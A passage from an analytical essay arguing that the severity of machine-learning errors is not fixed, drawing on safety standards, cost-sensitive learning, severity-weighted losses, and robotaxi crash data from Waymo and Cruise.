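Vonderhaar and colleagues state the first premise, the conclusion, and a softer form of the second premise. They omit the third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

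The first premise is true by definition, but the definition is about harms and the later steps are about mistakes. The conclusion follows only if the second premise is true of severity given an error. Showing that outcome grades or hazard ratings are fixed isn't enough.

Three considerations support the second premise, and the most intuitive is that nobody can undo a death or many serious injuries. A bank that wrongly blocks a payment can reduce the harm afterwards by releasing the payment and apologising, but a carmaker can't do the same for a pedestrian its car has killed. This difference between safety-critical domains and most others makes the premise plausible. But irreversibility only rules out repairing the harm afterwards. A car can still brake before the impact, and someone can still catch a wrong dose before the patient swallows it.

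Ratings also pass from a vehicle to its parts. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), which is about using machine learning in car software, describes how engineers rate a hazard, give the same rating to the goal of preventing it, and pass that rating on to every requirement they derive from the goal. A team that trains a pedestrian detector thus receives a rating that reflects what the car could do to a pedestrian. Training the detector cannot change this rating, so severity is fixed from the team's perspective.

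The hazard rating a team inherits doesn't depend on the domain alone. Schranner and colleagues consider a drivetrain fault that makes a car accelerate when the driver doesn't intend it to. A version of the car that accelerates harder leaves everyone less time to react and generally hits with more energy. Engineers therefore have to rate each version separately, or rate the worst one and apply the result to all.

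Under ISO 26262, engineers rate severity, exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation), and controllability (how easily people can control the event). According to Schranner and colleagues, severity and controllability depend on the technical design, but exposure does not. This is almost the reverse of the claim that severity is fixed, because exposure is one of the factors that determine probability.

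The third consideration comes from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method in which engineers list the ways each part can fail and usually score each failure for its severity, how often it occurs and how likely the team is to detect it. By a common convention, a team may lower the severity score only after changing the design, while better inspection or manufacturing can improve the other scores. This stops a team from making a worksheet look better just by deciding that a failure is less severe. The convention makes severity the hardest score to lower, but it also implies that a design change can lower it.

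The third premise has simpler support. People who train a predictive model choose its examples, structure and training method, but not the speed of a car, the strength of a drug or the number of doctors who read a scan. Most of what determines how bad the harm will be therefore lies outside the model. The premise is close to true for a company that only supplies a detector to a carmaker, although even a supplier can influence which kinds of mistakes its model makes.

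### Controls that reduce severity

The strongest evidence against the second premise is that safety standards list severity as something to reduce. Under inherently safe design, guidance from the Bureau of Indian Standards gives manufacturers three options: eliminate the hazard, reduce the probability of harm or reduce its severity. Its examples of reducing severity are a weak, slow motor, which does less damage if it squeezes someone, and a power supply below 42 volts. Instructions can also reduce severity, for example by advising people to rinse immediately after contact with a hazardous substance. Van Vroonhoven likewise describes protective measures as lowering the probability of harm, its severity or both.

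The guidance names software failure as a case where the probability of harm may be impossible to estimate, and it tells manufacturers to judge such risks by severity alone. It says they should first try to prevent the dangerous situation, or keep it from leading to harm, and make the harm less severe only if they can't. Reducing severity is therefore the fallback, which gives some support to the view that prevention matters more. But this advice is for cases where nobody knows the error rate well, so a manufacturer told to keep lowering that rate would have little to check its progress against.

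Most of the examples involve physical energy, which engineers can limit with a smaller motor or a lower voltage. The options for reducing severity look narrower when the harm comes from wrong information, which gives the fixed-severity claim some support. For a blood analyser that reports an incorrect result, the guidance suggests automatic calibration, reliable reference materials and an instruction to check the calibration. These measures make a wrong result less likely but no less harmful once a doctor has acted on it. A model that reads scans is more like the blood analyser than the motor, because it also causes harm through wrong information.

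Car safety also allows both approaches. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that a safety goal usually aims to prevent the malfunction, reduce its severity, make it easier for the driver to control, or some combination of these. In practice, engineers may try prevention first. NHTSA's report on lane centring sets five safety goals, such as preventing the system from steering too little, and none of them is to make the resulting crash less severe. The agency's ratings vary by speed and by whether pedestrians are present, so the analysts didn't regard severity as the same in every situation.

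Some systems have parts whose only job is to make failures less severe. Abbas and Joyce (2017), in *Methods for Analyzing Severity Mitigation in FMEA*, describe mechanisms, usually in software, that detect a failure and limit the damage. They compare three ways of recording these mechanisms in an FMEA. A good method has to cover three cases: the mechanism acts after a failure, it doesn't act after a failure, and it acts when nothing has failed. They recommend the method that covers all three cases, fits the existing worksheets and links the analysis of each part to that of the larger system.

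If the mechanism acts on a share m of failures, the severity given an error is

m × s₁ + (1 − m) × s₀,

where s₁ is the average harm when it acts and s₀ the average harm when it doesn't. Suppose failures occur once in 10,000 trips, with an average harm of 100 without the mechanism and 20 with it. If it acts nine times in ten, the average harm per failure falls from 100 to 28, and expected harm falls from 0.01 to 0.0028 per trip.

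A mechanism that reduces severity can also cause harm by acting when nothing has failed. An automatic brake, for example, may stop a car for no reason and cause the driver behind to hit it. If needless actions happen once in 1,000 trips and do an average harm of 5, they add 0.005 per trip. The total is then 0.0078, so the mechanism removes only 22% of the original harm instead of 72%. If they happen twice as often, the car is more dangerous than it was without the mechanism. According to the guidance to ISO 14971, a control for one risk can create or increase others, and manufacturers must check for this. Even when severity can be reduced in principle, reducing it may be a poor use of money in a particular product.

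### The model and the system

The third premise is roughly true of a model but false of the system that contains it. The ISO 14971 guidance gives the example of a mechanical ventilator whose software fails and pushes air into a patient's airway at too high a pressure. The preferred solution is a blower that cannot produce high pressure, and the next best is a valve that releases the excess. Neither makes the software fail less often, but both lower the average harm per software failure.

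Defenders of the argument could reply that by "mistake" they mean a failure of the whole system, such as a collision or a missed diagnosis, that happens despite all the safeguards. This makes the second premise more plausible, since a collision leaves much less room to limit the damage than a missed detection does. But the third premise then no longer leads to a conclusion that favours spending on the model's accuracy, because a second sensor or a second doctor makes system failures rarer without any change to the model.

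The argument therefore depends on using "mistake" in two senses. If it means an error by the model, its severity depends on the rest of the system, which somebody can usually change. If it means a failure of the whole system, its severity may be nearly fixed, but reducing its probability isn't only the model designer's job. The definition can't settle how nearly fixed the severity is, because that depends on facts about roads and clinics.

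Something like the original conclusion can still be justified when different companies make the detector and the vehicle. The detector's supplier may have no say over the vehicle, so it is reasonable to tell that supplier to reduce errors. But the carmaker has to decide how much to spend on a better detector and how much on better brakes, and the argument doesn't help with that decision.

### "As far as possible"

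Even if all three premises were true, they would show at most that lowering the error rate is the only way to reduce risk, not how far to lower it. A model with a reject option can avoid every error by declining every case, but it would then be useless, and the cases would go to people, who also make mistakes.

Medical regulation uses similar wording, with limits. Local rules may require manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" or to a level as low as reasonably practicable, and van Vroonhoven explains that manufacturers can use technical standards or specific legal limits to determine when they have done enough. These rules also apply to risk, so a manufacturer can satisfy them by reducing severity. When further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer may weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefits. The ISO 14971 guidance excludes business advantages from that comparison.

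In high-frequency surgery, for example, a badly attached electrode can burn the patient. Following the relevant standard makes burns rare but doesn't eliminate them. The guidance concludes that the benefit of the surgery outweighs the remaining burns. A rule that errors must be cut as far as possible, regardless of benefit, could keep such a device out of hospitals while its maker tried to eliminate the last few failures.

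"Possible" can fairly be read as possible at a reasonable cost and without making the model useless, but deciding what cost is reasonable requires estimating how much harm each avoided error would have caused. Errors also differ in severity. A new version of a model can make fewer errors overall but more fatal ones, which can increase the expected harm.

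## What a model's loss function assumes about severity

A model's loss function, the formula that sets the penalty for each prediction during training, partly determines which errors the model makes. The usual loss functions don't account for how much harm a mistake would do. Developers can penalize some errors more than others, but someone has to decide how bad each error is.

### Expected loss and accuracy

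Let x be an input, such as a scan, y the correct answer and h(x) the model's prediction. The loss L(h(x), y) is the penalty for predicting h(x) when the answer is y. The expected loss is the average penalty over all the cases the model could meet, weighted by how often they occur:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)].

Developers can't calculate this average because they don't know the exact distribution of future cases. They use the average over m training examples instead:

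R_emp(h) = (1/m) × Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest average training loss. Varshney explains that this average approaches the expected loss as the number of training examples, m, grows, provided the examples come independently from the population the model will serve.

The simplest loss function assigns 1 to an error and 0 to a correct answer. The expected loss is then the error rate, and accuracy is 1 minus the error rate. Treating this loss as harm means giving every error a severity of 1. Accuracy therefore measures safety only if all errors are equally severe, or at least if the models being compared have the same average severity of their errors.

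Neural networks usually train on a smoother penalty called cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability, but it has the same limitation. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that standard losses weight every example equally, although safety engineers know that some cases are more severe. Unless someone changes the weights, a pedestrian just in front of the car counts no more than one far down the road.

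### Costs and the decision threshold

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out how to make decisions when errors have different costs. The starting point is a cost matrix, which lists the cost of each combination of prediction and truth. For a cancer test, with correct answers costing nothing, it is:

| | Patient is healthy | Patient has cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Model reports no cancer | 0 | c_FN |
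| Model reports cancer | c_FP | 0 |

Here c_FN is the cost of a false negative and c_FP the cost of a false positive. Suppose the model gives a patient a probability p of having cancer. Reporting cancer is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Reporting no cancer has an expected cost of p × c_FN. Reporting cancer is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

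which means that p must exceed the threshold

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If the two errors are equally severe, the threshold is 50%. Elkan points out that standard learning methods use this threshold implicitly. If a missed cancer has a severity of 100 and a needless biopsy has a severity of 1, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Doctors should then offer a biopsy to a patient with a 2% chance of cancer, even though the patient almost certainly doesn't have it. Only the ratio of the severities matters, so severities of 1,000 and 10 give the same threshold.

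All the costs must also be measured from the same baseline, and Elkan shows that those in a widely used set of loan data were not. In the cancer example, an analyst might assign a cost of 100 to a missed cancer and a benefit of 100 to a detected one. This counts the benefit of detection twice and halves the threshold to about 0.5%.

### Two models for the same patients

Suppose 10,000 patients take a test and 100 of them have cancer. The hospital can choose between two models, with the same costs as before:

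| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 70% | 95% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients cleared) | 99% | 92% |
| Missed cancers | 30 | 5 |
| Needless biopsies | 99 | 792 |
| Total errors | 129 | 797 |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 92.0% |
| Total harm | 3,099 | 1,292 |
| Average harm per error | 24.0 | 1.6 |

Model B makes six times as many errors as Model A but causes less than half the harm. Accuracy is even more misleading for a model that classifies everyone as healthy. Its 99% accuracy is higher than that of A or B, but it misses all 100 cancers and causes 10,000 units of harm.

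A missed cancer scores 100 and a needless biopsy scores 1 whichever model the hospital uses. Yet the average severity of an error is about 15 times lower with model B, because most of its errors are needless biopsies. A and B could be the same trained model with two different thresholds. This contradicts the premise that a model's designer controls only how often it makes mistakes, since the designer also influences which mistakes it makes.

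Defenders of the fixed-severity claim can correctly reply that model B makes no harm milder. It misses 5 cancers instead of 30, so it lowers the probability of the severe harm, as they recommend. But a rule that mistakes must be as rare as possible would choose model A, which makes fewer in total. To favor model B, they have to recommend making severe mistakes rarer even if that means accepting more mild ones, and nobody can say how many more to accept without comparing their severity.

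### When the ranking changes

If a missed cancer has severity r and a needless biopsy still has severity 1, model A's total harm is 30r + 99 and model B's is 5r + 792. The totals are equal when r = 693/25, or about 28.

| Cost of a missed cancer | Threshold p* | Harm from model A | Harm from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 129 | 797 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 399 | 842 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3,099 | 1,292 |
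| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30,099 | 5,792 |

Someone who thinks a missed cancer is 10 times as bad as a needless biopsy should choose model A, and someone who thinks it is 100 times as bad should choose model B. People can agree on a model without agreeing on an exact figure, as long as they agree on whether it is above or below 28.

The harm ratio at which model B becomes better also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 10,000 patients had cancer, model A would miss 3 on average and model B 0.5. If a missed cancer were 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, model A would do about 400 units of harm and model B about 849. Model B would be better only if the ratio exceeded about 280. A model that is safer in a clinic for high-risk patients may therefore do more harm in general screening.

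For this reason, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test models across a range of thresholds and disease rates. Its review of papers at major machine-learning conferences found that most evaluations used a single fixed threshold or covered only the highest-ranked cases.

### Adding severity to training

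*Predict then optimize or predict and optimize* describes three ways to account for the costs of errors. Developers can change the mix of examples before training, change the loss function during training, or move the decision threshold afterwards.

Abrecht and colleagues explain that the training data for models that detect people and vehicles from a car's sensors already reflect exposure, because common situations appear more often, but engineers have to add severity themselves. They can give severe cases a larger weight in the loss, include extra copies of them (oversampling), or remove some mild cases (undersampling). Including each image of a child stepping into the road 50 times has the same effect on the total loss as giving it a weight of 50.

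Elkan showed that to move a method from its usual 50% threshold to p* by resampling, developers should multiply the number of negative examples by p*/(1 − p*), which equals c_FP/c_FN. In the cancer example this is 1/100, so they would keep all 100 patients with cancer but only 99 of the 9,900 healthy patients, discarding most of the data. Elkan also found that changing the proportion of negative examples has little effect on some standard methods, and recommends training on the data as they are and setting the threshold afterwards.

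Research on neural networks gives some support to this advice. In the experiments of *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), weights changed a network's decisions early in training, but after enough training, most weight ratios up to 256 to 1 gave results indistinguishable from using no weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the effect of weights also faded on small photographs, and suggests that large networks can separate the training examples regardless of the weights. Once a network gets every training example right with high confidence, all the penalties are close to zero, and multiplying them by 100 changes little. Weights should matter more when developers use regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data.

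Moving the threshold works well only if the model's probabilities are accurate near it. With a 1% threshold, the decision depends on telling a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance. Elkan notes that some methods rank cases well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and suggests finding the threshold for these methods by experiment.

A threshold also can't correct every kind of error. If a car's model places a truck a metre too far away, the car may brake too late, while placing it a metre too close usually just makes the car more cautious. Standard measures of position can penalise both errors equally. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss that gives more weight to the side of an object nearest the car. In tests on recorded drives, adding this loss to SparseDrive, a model that turns sensor data into a planned path, reduced the collision rate from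 0.111% to 0.078%, averaged over ten training runs. The standard detection score also fell, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the version with more collisions.

In medical imaging, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, multiply the usual cross-entropy penalty by 20 when the model calls a malignant growth benign and by 5 when it calls a benign one malignant. Confusing two benign conditions, or two malignant ones, keeps a multiplier of 1. They compared this with focal loss, a common method that concentrates on hard examples:

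| Images (type of network) | Cancers missed, focal loss | Cancers missed, severity-weighted | Accuracy, focal loss | Accuracy, severity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (ResNet-50) | 39.4% | 18.2% | 80.9% | 76.1% |
| Breast tissue (ResNet-50) | 3.0% | 2.4% | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Prostate tissue (ViT-B16) | 10.7% | 0.8% | 71.1% | 57.8% |

The skin-lesion model missed fewer than half as many cancers, but its accuracy fell by about five points. Ordinary class weights also reduced missed cancers on those images, to 25.7%, so the effect of weights doesn't always fade. When Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates lowered the penalty for false alarms from 5 to 1, the skin-lesion model missed only 3.6% of cancers but apparently called most lesions malignant. None of their four comparison methods was an ordinary model with a lower threshold for reporting cancer. The experiment therefore shows that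 severity weights can change which errors a model makes, but not that a special loss does this better than Elkan's simpler method.

When a disease is graded, the loss function needs a finer matrix, with a penalty for each pair of predicted and true grades. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) proposes penalties that increase with the distance between the two grades and can differ for underestimates and overestimates.

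### Measuring harm instead of counting errors

Severity weights can also change how researchers judge a finished model. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimate how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. On one set of recorded drives, CenterPoint reported more cars that weren't there than AB3DMOT did (40,172 against 36,239), but its false detections tended to cause less braking, and its total unnecessary slowing was a third lower than AB3DMOT's.

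On a second set of recordings, AB3DMOT had both fewer phantom cars and less needless slowing. The scores are also rough, since about 90% of the missed cars rated critical on the first set were outside the self-driving car's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find errors that deserve a closer look, not to certify that a car is safe.

Liao and colleagues report earlier simulations that provide better evidence that such scores track danger. The rate of simulated collisions had an absolute correlation of 0.93 with a safety-weighted detection score, compared with 0.70 for the most common detection score. The common score is therefore informative, but two models with similar common scores can have different collision rates.

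*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to computer-written reports on chest X-rays. A missed or invented finding is penalized 1 point if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change treatment without being urgent, 0.25 if it is minor, and 0 if it is harmless or expected. The resulting score ranked reports as three radiologists did in all 30 test cases, while no other score did so in more than 10. The team designed those cases to test the features it had built into the score, so a high result was likely. On 50 cases from an older collection, weighting errors by severity instead of counting them equally modestly raised the rank correlation with radiologists' counts of significant errors, from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80.

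Weighting errors by severity can matter even if it doesn't change which method is best. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about medical images and may decline some of them. Giving the most harmful errors nine times the weight of the least harmful left the ranking of methods almost unchanged. But on one dataset, it roughly halved the share of questions the models could answer while keeping the weighted error rate at or below 20%. On another dataset, that share rose slightly.

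### What an average loss leaves out

Even with the right severity weights, a low average loss doesn't guarantee safety. The weights can't make up for training data that come from the wrong population or lack rare cases, the two problems Varshney raised. For example, a weight of 1,000 on pedestrians in wheelchairs has no effect if the data contain none. If the data contain only three, the weight makes the model depend heavily on three images.

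Varshney adds that the people who use a model see a limited number of cases, so their results can be much worse than the average. Suppose a small clinic uses model B on 200 patients, two of whom have cancer. The expected harm is about 26 units, but in about 90% of such clinics the model misses no cancer and the harm averages about 16. In nearly all the others it misses one, and the harm is about 116. Varshney suggests that the largest error matters more than the average when a model will serve only a handful of patients.

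One remedy is to choose the model that does least badly under the worst assumption. Varshney describes minimising

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)],

where θ is something unknown, such as how common a disease is, and R*(θ) is the lowest expected loss anyone could achieve if they knew it. Suppose the hospital doesn't know whether 1% or 0.1% of its patients have cancer, and A and B are the only models available. At 1%, model A does 1,807 more units of harm than model B. At 0.1%, model B does about 449 more than model A. The rule therefore chooses model B. It needs no probability for either assumption, but somebody still has to decide which assumptions to include.

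Varshney also objects that a standard loss depends only on the prediction and the correct answer, while the harm to people may also depend on the input. For example, if a biopsy is five times as dangerous for a frail patient, the threshold for that patient rises from 1% to 5/105, or about 4.8%.

Some newer scores account for how the severity of the same error varies from case to case. Baharoon and colleagues do not penalise a missed calcification of the aorta in a 75-year-old but may penalise it in a 25-year-old, in whom it is unusual. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) weights a missed pedestrian partly by impact speed and the pedestrian's age. In the injury model it uses, the odds of death at a given speed are about eight times higher at age 80 than at 40.

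Gamerdinger and colleagues tested their safety score on 159 simulated scenarios that each ended in a collision between two vehicles. The simulated detector had an average F1 score of 0.974 out of 1, where F1 combines the share of objects it found with the share of its reports that were correct. Its average safety score for detecting objects was only 0.697, and the lowest was 0.019. They chose scenarios with accidents, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic.

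### Who sets the costs

Developers often set the weights themselves. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) gives a weight of 0.23 to test images of pedestrians hidden behind vehicles, 0.19 to images taken at night and 0.05 to blurred ones. These weights reflect both how common each situation is and how severe a miss would be. Including frequency may be reasonable for choosing test cases, but a training loss would then count it twice, since common situations already appear more often in the data. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, a language model drafted the harm levels for the medical questions and the researchers reviewed them. Baharoon and colleagues worked with chest radiologists, who know more than developers about the consequences of a mistake but don't bear them.

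Patients, who bear the consequences of diagnostic errors, can weigh those errors very differently from health professionals. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, asked 75 patients and 50 professionals about a scan for bowel cancer. To find one more cancer, the median patient would accept 4,250 extra false positives, the highest number offered, while the median professional would accept 1,250. Of the 72 patients in the analysis, 27 refused to trade at any level.

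These answers may not be good estimates of severity. Boone and colleagues told patients that a false positive leads to a colonoscopy, which perforates the bowel in about 1 in 500 procedures. Taken literally, the answers imply that the median patient would accept eight or nine perforated bowels for each extra cancer found. Many patients may simply have wanted the test that finds the most cancers.

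A newer survey of 1,018 people in the UK supports that interpretation. In *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026), about two-thirds of respondents chose screening almost regardless of its harms, and only about a quarter weighed the harms against the benefits. The study's estimates imply that people consider one false negative about as bad as 11 false positives. This figure is low partly because the survey counted cancer deaths separately. Other studies asked how many false positives people would accept to save one life, and *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* lists answers of about 48, 205, and 500 or more.

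A ratio of 11 would favour model A in the example above, and a ratio of 1,250 would favour model B. Neither is an official value for the harm of a missed cancer relative to a false positive, and a false positive meant something different in each survey. But a hospital that relied on the wrong ratio could do serious harm. If it chose model A because it believed the ratio was 10, and the true ratio was 1,000, it would cause 30,099 units of harm instead of the 5,792 it would have caused with model B. The opposite mistake, choosing model B for a ratio of 1,000 when the true ratio was 10, would cause 842 units instead of 399.

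A wrong severity weight is also hard to notice, because a developer who uses it in both training and testing will get a good score. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the number of each kind of error next to any weighted total. Anyone who knows that model A missed 30 cancers and caused 99 needless biopsies can then recalculate the total with their own weights.

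## Driving: how far the severity of a crash can be changed

How badly a car injures someone depends heavily on its speed at impact, and a car can often slow down before impact even after making a mistake. Injuries also depend on the car's shape and what it does after a collision, both of which engineers can change. Driving is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that severity is fixed, although some cars hit people without slowing down.

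### Speed and injury

The kinetic energy of a car with mass m and speed v is

E = ½mv².

Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the energy. The car's mass makes little difference to how badly a pedestrian is hurt, because even a small car is much heavier than a person. But the energy the person's body absorbs grows roughly with the square of the speed.

The square also affects braking. If a car brakes steadily from speed v₀ with deceleration a, its speed after a distance d is

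v = √(v₀² − 2ad).

Each metre of braking removes the same amount of energy, so a car loses less speed in the first metres than in the last. Suppose a car travelling at 30 mph can just stop in front of a pedestrian. A car that starts braking at the same spot from 40 mph is still travelling at √(40² − 30²), or about 26 mph, when it reaches the pedestrian.

To find out what such speeds do to people, Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average height, their formula for the chance of death at v kilometres an hour simplifies to about

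p = 1 / (1 + e^(8.54 − 0.123v)).

Every extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds of death by about 3.4. The study's own estimates, which differ slightly from the formula because of rounding, are:

| Impact speed | Chance of death | Energy compared with 20 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 31 mph (50 km/h) | 10% | 2.4 times |
| 37 mph (59 km/h) | 25% | 3.4 times |
| 42 mph (68 km/h) | 50% | 4.5 times |
| 48 mph (77 km/h) | 75% | 5.7 times |
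| 53 mph (86 km/h) | 90% | 7.1 times |

At 20 mph the chance of death is only about 1%, according to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a summary of the study. Between 20 and 31 mph, the chance of death thus rises tenfold while the energy rises 2.4 times, so energy, though a useful guide to severity, isn't a measure of injury.

The chance of a serious injury (grade 3 or higher on the AIS, or death) reaches 10% at 15 mph, about 32% at 25 mph and 50% at 30 mph. The ISO 26262 classes also use a 10% test, so the hazard rating of "car hits pedestrian" depends on speed. An impact with an adult pedestrian below about 15 mph would not reach class S2, while one above about 31 mph would be in S3.

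Severity can also depend on the shape of the vehicle. At 27 mph, the average speed in the sample, a car of median height had a 30% chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian, and a pickup truck with a front end 13 inches higher had a 62% chance. At 15 mph, height made little difference, with chances of 9% and 11%. The risk of death also rose with height, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

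The sample is small and mostly urban, and it excludes everyone under 16. The databases also contain too many severe crashes, so Monfort and Mueller reweighted the data to match national figures. An earlier study, based on American crashes from the 1990s, found that the risk of death reached 10% at 24 mph instead of 31 mph. The exact risk at a given speed is therefore uncertain, but both studies found that it rises steeply as speed increases.

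### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a driverless car operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described the crash in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling empty at 17 mph. The girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the road and ran between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

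The NTSB's account gives no impact speed. In Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the company puts it at under 6 mph. It also estimates, from a computer model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the energy at impact was less than

(6/17)² ≈ 1/8

of what it would have been without braking, and less than

(6/14)² ≈ 1/5

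of what it would have been with the human driver. The difference between the car and the modelled human comes down to a fraction of a second. If both braked at 7 metres per second squared, which is a hard stop on a dry road, the car would have needed about 2.3 metres more braking than the human to reach 6 mph instead of 14. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in about 0.3 seconds.

On this account, the crash is a clear example of a car reducing the severity of a collision it could no longer avoid. But the account assumes that the modelled driver approaches at the same 17 mph, which is open to dispute. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of the school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, wanted Waymo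 to release its video so that others could see what the girl was doing before she emerged.

Waymo's own figures imply that the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph, assuming she appeared at the same distance. The braking reduced the square of the car's speed by at least 17² − 6² = 253, and the square of 15 is only 225. The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph one.

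By the same calculation, the human driver's braking removes 17² − 14² = 93, so a person with those reactions who had already slowed to 11 mph would have hit her at about 5 mph at most. Slowing by 6 mph beforehand would thus have reduced the impact speed about as much as the car's faster reactions did.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an inquiry into whether the car drove cautiously enough given the time of day and the children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. As of March, the NTSB had not determined the probable cause, and neither agency appears to have published a finding since. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in November over school-bus violations, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

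### The Cruise collision

A car can also make a collision worse after the impact. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. An engineering firm that Cruise hired concluded that the driverless car could not have predicted this. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car slowed slightly just before it hit her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

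The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side collision. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, because a car that stays in the lane may cause another crash. The car drove on for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, write that the dragging "likely further injured" her. It is hard to say how much, since the first car and the Cruise car's wheel had already hurt her. An impact at 7.7 mph rarely causes serious injury, but a curve of injury against impact speed doesn't account for the harm from being dragged.

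Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, they might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay where they were. Changing that behaviour would reduce the average harm that follows a first impact, without preventing the impact itself. If the fixed-severity claim were true, such a reduction would be nearly impossible.

The pull-over manoeuvre was itself a safeguard, so the case also shows a problem with the "safe fail" that Vonderhaar and colleagues recommend. Moving to the kerb is safe after some failures and dangerous after others, so the car has to identify which kind has occurred. Here, the car misclassified the collision, and the severity of this second error depended on what the engineers had programmed the car to do next.

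### The crash record

Two collisions can show that severity can be changed, but not how often cars change it. Waymo publishes how its crashes compare with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the estimate for human drivers, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison.

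Teoh and colleagues at IIHS independently compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes by self-driving cars, while human drivers often don't report crashes. To make the records comparable, the three researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Even counting the "maybes", only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample, which included other companies' cars, passed this test. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

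Both comparisons suggest that driverless cars crash less often. They also seem to show that the crashes are milder. In Waymo's data, serious-injury crashes fell to 5% of the human figure while all injury crashes fell to 18%. The share of injury crashes that were serious was therefore

5% / 18% ≈ 28%

of the human share. The unrounded percentages give 29%. In numbers of crashes, they imply that about 3 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes were serious (1.6%), against 58 of 1,024 in the benchmark (5.7%).

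### Are the crashes really milder?

The ratio is imprecise because it rests on only three serious crashes. One more would raise it from 29% to about 39%. A 95% confidence interval for the count, treating the benchmark as exact, gives a ratio between about 6% and 85%. But chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If Waymo's injury crashes were serious as often as human drivers', about ten of the 183 would have been serious, and the probability of three or fewer would be below 1%.

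Reporting differences could also produce a gap. Waymo counts any alleged injury, however small, while human drivers leave many minor injuries unreported. Waymo's benchmark therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, but it makes no such correction for serious crashes. If people fail to report some of those too, the true human share is higher than 5.7% and the gap is larger. For reporting alone to explain the gap, about 80% of human injury crashes would have to go unreported, assuming police hear of every serious one. A smaller problem is that Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that confirms the injury, so some of its serious crashes may be missing for a time.

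The mix of crashes is a more plausible explanation:

| Injury crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At intersections, between vehicles | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle only | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

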